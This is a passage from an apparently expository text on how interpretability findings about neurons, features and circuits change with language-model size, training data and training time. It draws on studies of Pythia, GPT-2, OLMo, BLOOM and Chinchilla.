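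F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of examples the probe flags that really have the feature, and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags.

On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons. Features for programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but those for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

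Gurnee and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The first is that models learn features in order of frequency, as in the quantization model, so small models already have the common features and only larger ones have a neuron to spare for rarer facts. The second is splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrow ones.

Splitting can make a feature look less well represented in the larger model. Suppose a test set has 100 tokens in capital letters: 50 abbreviations, 30 constants in computer code and 20 from people shouting online. If a small model has one neuron that responds to exactly these tokens, its F1 is 1. If a larger model has a separate neuron for each kind, the best single neuron has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A probe that uses all three neurons (k = 3) brings the larger model's F1 back to 1. SAE latents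 split in a similar way, but that splitting results from the researcher choosing a bigger dictionary, whereas the number of neurons is a property of the model itself.

A feature may also need several neurons because it is in superposition. In Pythia-1B, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, and only their sum distinguished the phrase almost perfectly. Researchers can tell superposition from a group of specialized neurons, such as neurons for different types of athlete, by checking which neurons are active together. Neurons that share one feature in superposition respond to the same input, while the athlete neurons respond to different people.

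The average trend may partly arise because larger models have more neurons to search. Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000 of these neurons, and Pythia-70m has about 12,000. The best of 524,000 will tend to match a feature more closely, even if neurons are no more specialized on average. The study also reports results from the layer with the best test score, and the larger model has more layers to choose from.

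A feature can also keep its own neuron in a larger model even though that neuron matters much less. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in Pythia-70m but by only 0.2 per cent in Pythia-6.9B. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Someone who extrapolated from the small model would greatly overestimate how much the large model depends on its French neuron.

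Many features had a dedicated neuron at some model sizes and not at others, with no clear pattern. Gurnee and colleagues had only one model of each size, so the random starting weights could explain some of these changes.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

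They then repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer as a baseline. If individual neurons had no special role, these mixtures would match just as well. A neuron counted as universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 would qualify.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) passed, compared with about 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small and 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M. The share is smaller in the larger GPT-2 model, but Pythia-160M has a share close to GPT-2 medium's even though it is close in size to GPT-2 small. These three models therefore give no clear evidence of a trend with size.

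Counting matching neurons can underestimate how much two models share. If each training run spreads features over neurons differently, two runs could have all their features in common but few matching neurons. The low percentages therefore don't mean that about 99 per cent of features differ between runs.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, which is what we'd expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Some responded to a particular letter, some to the token after a comma, and others to medical text. Their closest matches in the other models also tended to be at a similar depth.

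A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons, which recur across seeds, appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80 per cent stayed universal at later checkpoints, so a neuron that is universal partway through training is likely to be universal at the end, at least in models of this size. Switching off the universal neurons significantly increased the loss, which shows that the models were using them.

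### Circuits in the Pythia family

Features affect a model's behaviour through the components that compute and use them. A circuit is the smallest set of attention heads and feedforward blocks that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace all activity outside it with activity from a different input and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

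In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They accepted a circuit if it kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Their most detailed analysis concerned sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

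Pythia's method has three steps. Early heads detect that "John" has already occurred. A second group passes on this information so that later heads ignore that name. A third group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one.

Different heads carried out these steps at different points in training. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In another task, a head in layer 5 that continued sequences such as numbers and days faded late in training, while one in layer 11 took over. But the three-step method persisted once it had formed, and it also appeared in the larger models. Chughtai and colleagues saw something similar in their tiny networks, which learned the same general algorithm using different features.

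To measure this stability, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of removing the expected heads with the effect of removing everything that could influence the same step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the total effect, and more than 70 per cent for the last step. Because the team was testing for a known algorithm, we can't tell from these percentages what the remaining components were doing. Pythia-160m lacked one kind of head that the larger models used in the first step.

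Abilities appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Heads that continue repeated patterns emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the name-copying heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the John-and-Mary task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as fast as Pythia-160m.

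Circuits in larger models tended to have more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.60 to 0.90 across four tasks. With at most six models, only the correlation of 0.90 would be statistically significant by the usual standard. Pythia-160m has 156 attention heads and feedforward blocks in total, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. A circuit could therefore triple in size from the smaller model to the larger and still make up a smaller share of the model.

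The results of Tigges and colleagues are some of the best evidence that findings about mechanisms in small models carry over to larger ones. But they chose tasks that small models could do, and they caution that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of solutions.

### A mechanism that smaller models lacked

A year earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had studied an ability that smaller models lacked. They examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. The table shows the models' accuracy when scored by the letter and by the text of the answer. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

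| Model size | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to their option letters. Studying a small model's circuits therefore couldn't have shown how the 70B model does this. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability depends on size mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, so a small model trained on more of them might learn it too.

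The standard tools worked on the large model. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 feedforward blocks, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Copying the activity of these 45 components from one question into another usually made the model give the first question's answer. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

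Working out what information these heads use proved harder. Three dimensions were enough to reproduce how each head chose between A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list, so that the head attends to "the third item" whatever its label. They tested this by changing the prompts.

Changing the punctuation between the options mattered little. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions reproduced only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions apparently encode a mixture of list position and the specific letters A to D.

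A researcher who tested only ordinary questions would have accepted the simpler explanation. It isn't clear that size caused the difficulty, because the two smaller models lacked the mechanism and so couldn't serve as a comparison.

### Whether single units become easier to explain

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made individual units easier for people to understand. Human participants tried to make sense of units from nine vision models using two common interpretability methods, and units from the most recent models appeared to be harder to understand than those from older ones. The result doesn't support the idea that larger models use their extra room to give each unit one clear meaning. However, the nine models were deliberately diverse, so differences in design could have hidden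 a modest effect of size.

The result also depends on whether the unit studied is a neuron or a feature direction. If a larger model puts more features into superposition, its neurons could become harder to explain while the directions that encode its features stay just as easy to explain.

Explanations based only on a neuron's strongest responses can seem more accurate than they are. In Pythia-70m, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron that responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words with the same beginning. Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects the beginning of certain German words. A fair comparison between model sizes would have to test weaker responses as well.

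### How often a fact must appear in training

Which features form depends on the training text as well as model size. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured the text's effect in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by counting how often it mentions particular facts. They studied 25 relations, such as those linking a country to its capital or a musician to an instrument.

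A model's path from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet" runs through many non-linear layers. For some relations, though, a single affine map approximates the whole path:

o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object (trumpet). To estimate W, the team measured how small changes in s affect o and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. If the map is good, a researcher can use it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model predicts guitar instead of trumpet. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

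Causality rose with the number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Causality was consistently over 0.9 when the average count was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

The thresholds were the same early and late in training. If the pairs in a relation each appear together about ten times per billion tokens, OLMo-7B would reach its threshold after 100 billion tokens and OLMo-1B after 400 billion. On these figures, quadrupling the 1B model's training data would have the same effect as switching to the 7B model. If the frequencies of relations are also proportional to 1/rank, the 7B model would represent about four times as many relations linearly after training on the same text.

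This calculation takes the difference between the two OLMo models at face value, which is risky because they come from different releases, GPT-J was trained on another dataset, and Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about scale. The link with frequency is better supported, but it is still a correlation, and relations that people often write about may also be more regular in other ways.

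A model can also recall a fact correctly without representing it in this linear form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84 per cent accuracy, but causality for that relation was only 44 per cent. Each star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. By contrast, at an intermediate checkpoint, the relation between a food and its country had causality of 65 per cent but accuracy of only 42 per cent, although accuracy later caught up.

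The link between frequency and linearity partly carries over between model families. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo-7B that estimates how often a term appeared in training from how linear its relation is. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency for 65 per cent of objects, compared with 42 per cent for a predictor based on the model's output probabilities. In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were closer, at 49 and 41 per cent.

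### Features that appear and fade during training

Counts like these can explain when a chosen relation becomes linear, but the researcher has to choose the relation first. A crosscoder can find features in several checkpoints without a list. It is an SAE with one dictionary for all the checkpoints, much like the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four different models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, define it as

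f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c·x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c·f + b_dec^c

where c marks the checkpoint. Each latent has one strength for a token, in f, but a separate direction for each checkpoint. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, training should shrink the latent's direction there towards zero, because the loss penalizes long directions.

One study trained crosscoders on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. To see which latents helped the models match verbs to their subjects, it estimated how much removing each latent would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. It then expressed each checkpoint's effect as a share of the latent's total across checkpoints. If removing a latent changes the preference by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at three checkpoints, its shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

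Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The important latents early on tended to detect specific words or word pieces, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans", while later ones were more general. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and one for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points.

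Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off. Pythia did about equally well after training on 4 billion and 286 billion tokens but relied on partly different features. This is further evidence against Katta's premise that equal performance implies identical features.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some latents early in training worked in only one language, and later ones more often worked in several. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important latents after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, though accuracy had hardly changed. Hindi and Arabic continued to share fewer latents with the other languages.

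The shares leave out the sign of each effect, so they can hide a change of role. A latent that helps by 0.2 at the first checkpoint, does nothing at the second and hurts by 0.2 at the third has shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the same as if it had helped by 0.2 at the third. Bayazit and colleagues also interpreted the latents by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. Crosscoders from three random seeds all reconstructed the activations well, but repeat runs of ordinary SAEs show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that different runs learn the same latents.

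### In-context bindings above a billion parameters

Some information comes from the prompt and not from training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that pair six entities with six tasks, add distracting words, and then ask for one entity's task. The pairings are random in every prompt, so the model has to keep track of them. The researchers used a probe at the end of the prompt to try to read out the correct task, for which chance accuracy is 16.7 per cent.

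In Pythia-160M and 410M, probe accuracy stayed near that level throughout training. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, it rose to between 65 and 71 per cent. Accuracy therefore jumps between 410 million and a billion parameters and changes little in the larger models, whereas Wu and Wei fitted power laws to a gradual decline in probe error.

The estimate of where the jump occurs comes from only five models. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its published checkpoints had duplicate weights. Their results for a second family, OLMo-2, suggest a similar rise during training, but their release omits the code that produced the probe results, so other researchers cannot check how they chose the layers or built the prompts. The series for OLMo-2-7B also stops at 34 billion tokens. Even complete results would not confirm the jump, because the smallest OLMo-2 model they used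 has a billion parameters.

Probe accuracy also depends heavily on the test. When Ravulapalli and Chadha rebuilt the experiment with separate code, a probe of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B recovered the right task in 95 per cent of the prompts that the model got wrong. In another test, which changed the wording of the prompts between training and testing, the figure was 14 per cent, slightly below random guessing. That probe had only 20 training examples per task and read the final layer, so the change in wording may not be the only cause of the low score. But the result leaves some doubt about whether the probes found a general representation of the pairings.

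Steering gives some evidence that the probe's directions affect the model's answers. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, pushing activations towards the task the probe picked corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction. Earlier in training, at step 8,000, pushing towards the correct task corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's choice corrected only 56. So the model could already respond to the correct direction when the probe-guided method was still of little use.

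Directions can also move while a model continues to train. When Olmo-3-7B was trained further to write code, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86 to 71 per cent, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79 per cent. A researcher using only the original probe would have overestimated how much readable information the model had lost.

### What else changes with model size

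All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text, which makes the family unusually good for comparing sizes, although several other things change along with the number of parameters.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Feedforward neurons | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 | 730 |
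| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 | 210 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 | 43 |

The smallest model was trained on about 100 times as much text per parameter as the largest. By the end of training, it may have run out of capacity while the largest was still learning new features, so differences between the final checkpoints may reflect the models' stages of learning as well as their sizes.

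Width and depth usually grow together, but from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B the width doubles while the number of layers falls from 24 to 16. The in-context pairings became readable between these two sizes, so greater depth can't be the reason. Greater width could be, but the attention heads also changed. Pythia-1B has half as many per layer, each with four times as many dimensions.

In model families that follow Hoffmann's advice to increase training text in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model trains on about ten times as much text as a 7-billion-parameter one. Suppose the pairs in some relation appear together an average of 400 times in the smaller model's text and 4,000 times in the larger model's. If both models need an average of 1,000 appearances per pair to represent the relation linearly, only the larger one will do so, and the difference will come entirely from the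 data.

For a fairer comparison, a researcher could take a saved checkpoint of the larger model from when it had seen those pairs only 400 times and check whether the linear representation is already there. If it isn't, the extra text is the likely cause. If it is, size becomes a better explanation, though the researcher would still need repeat runs at both sizes to rule out an effect of the random seed.
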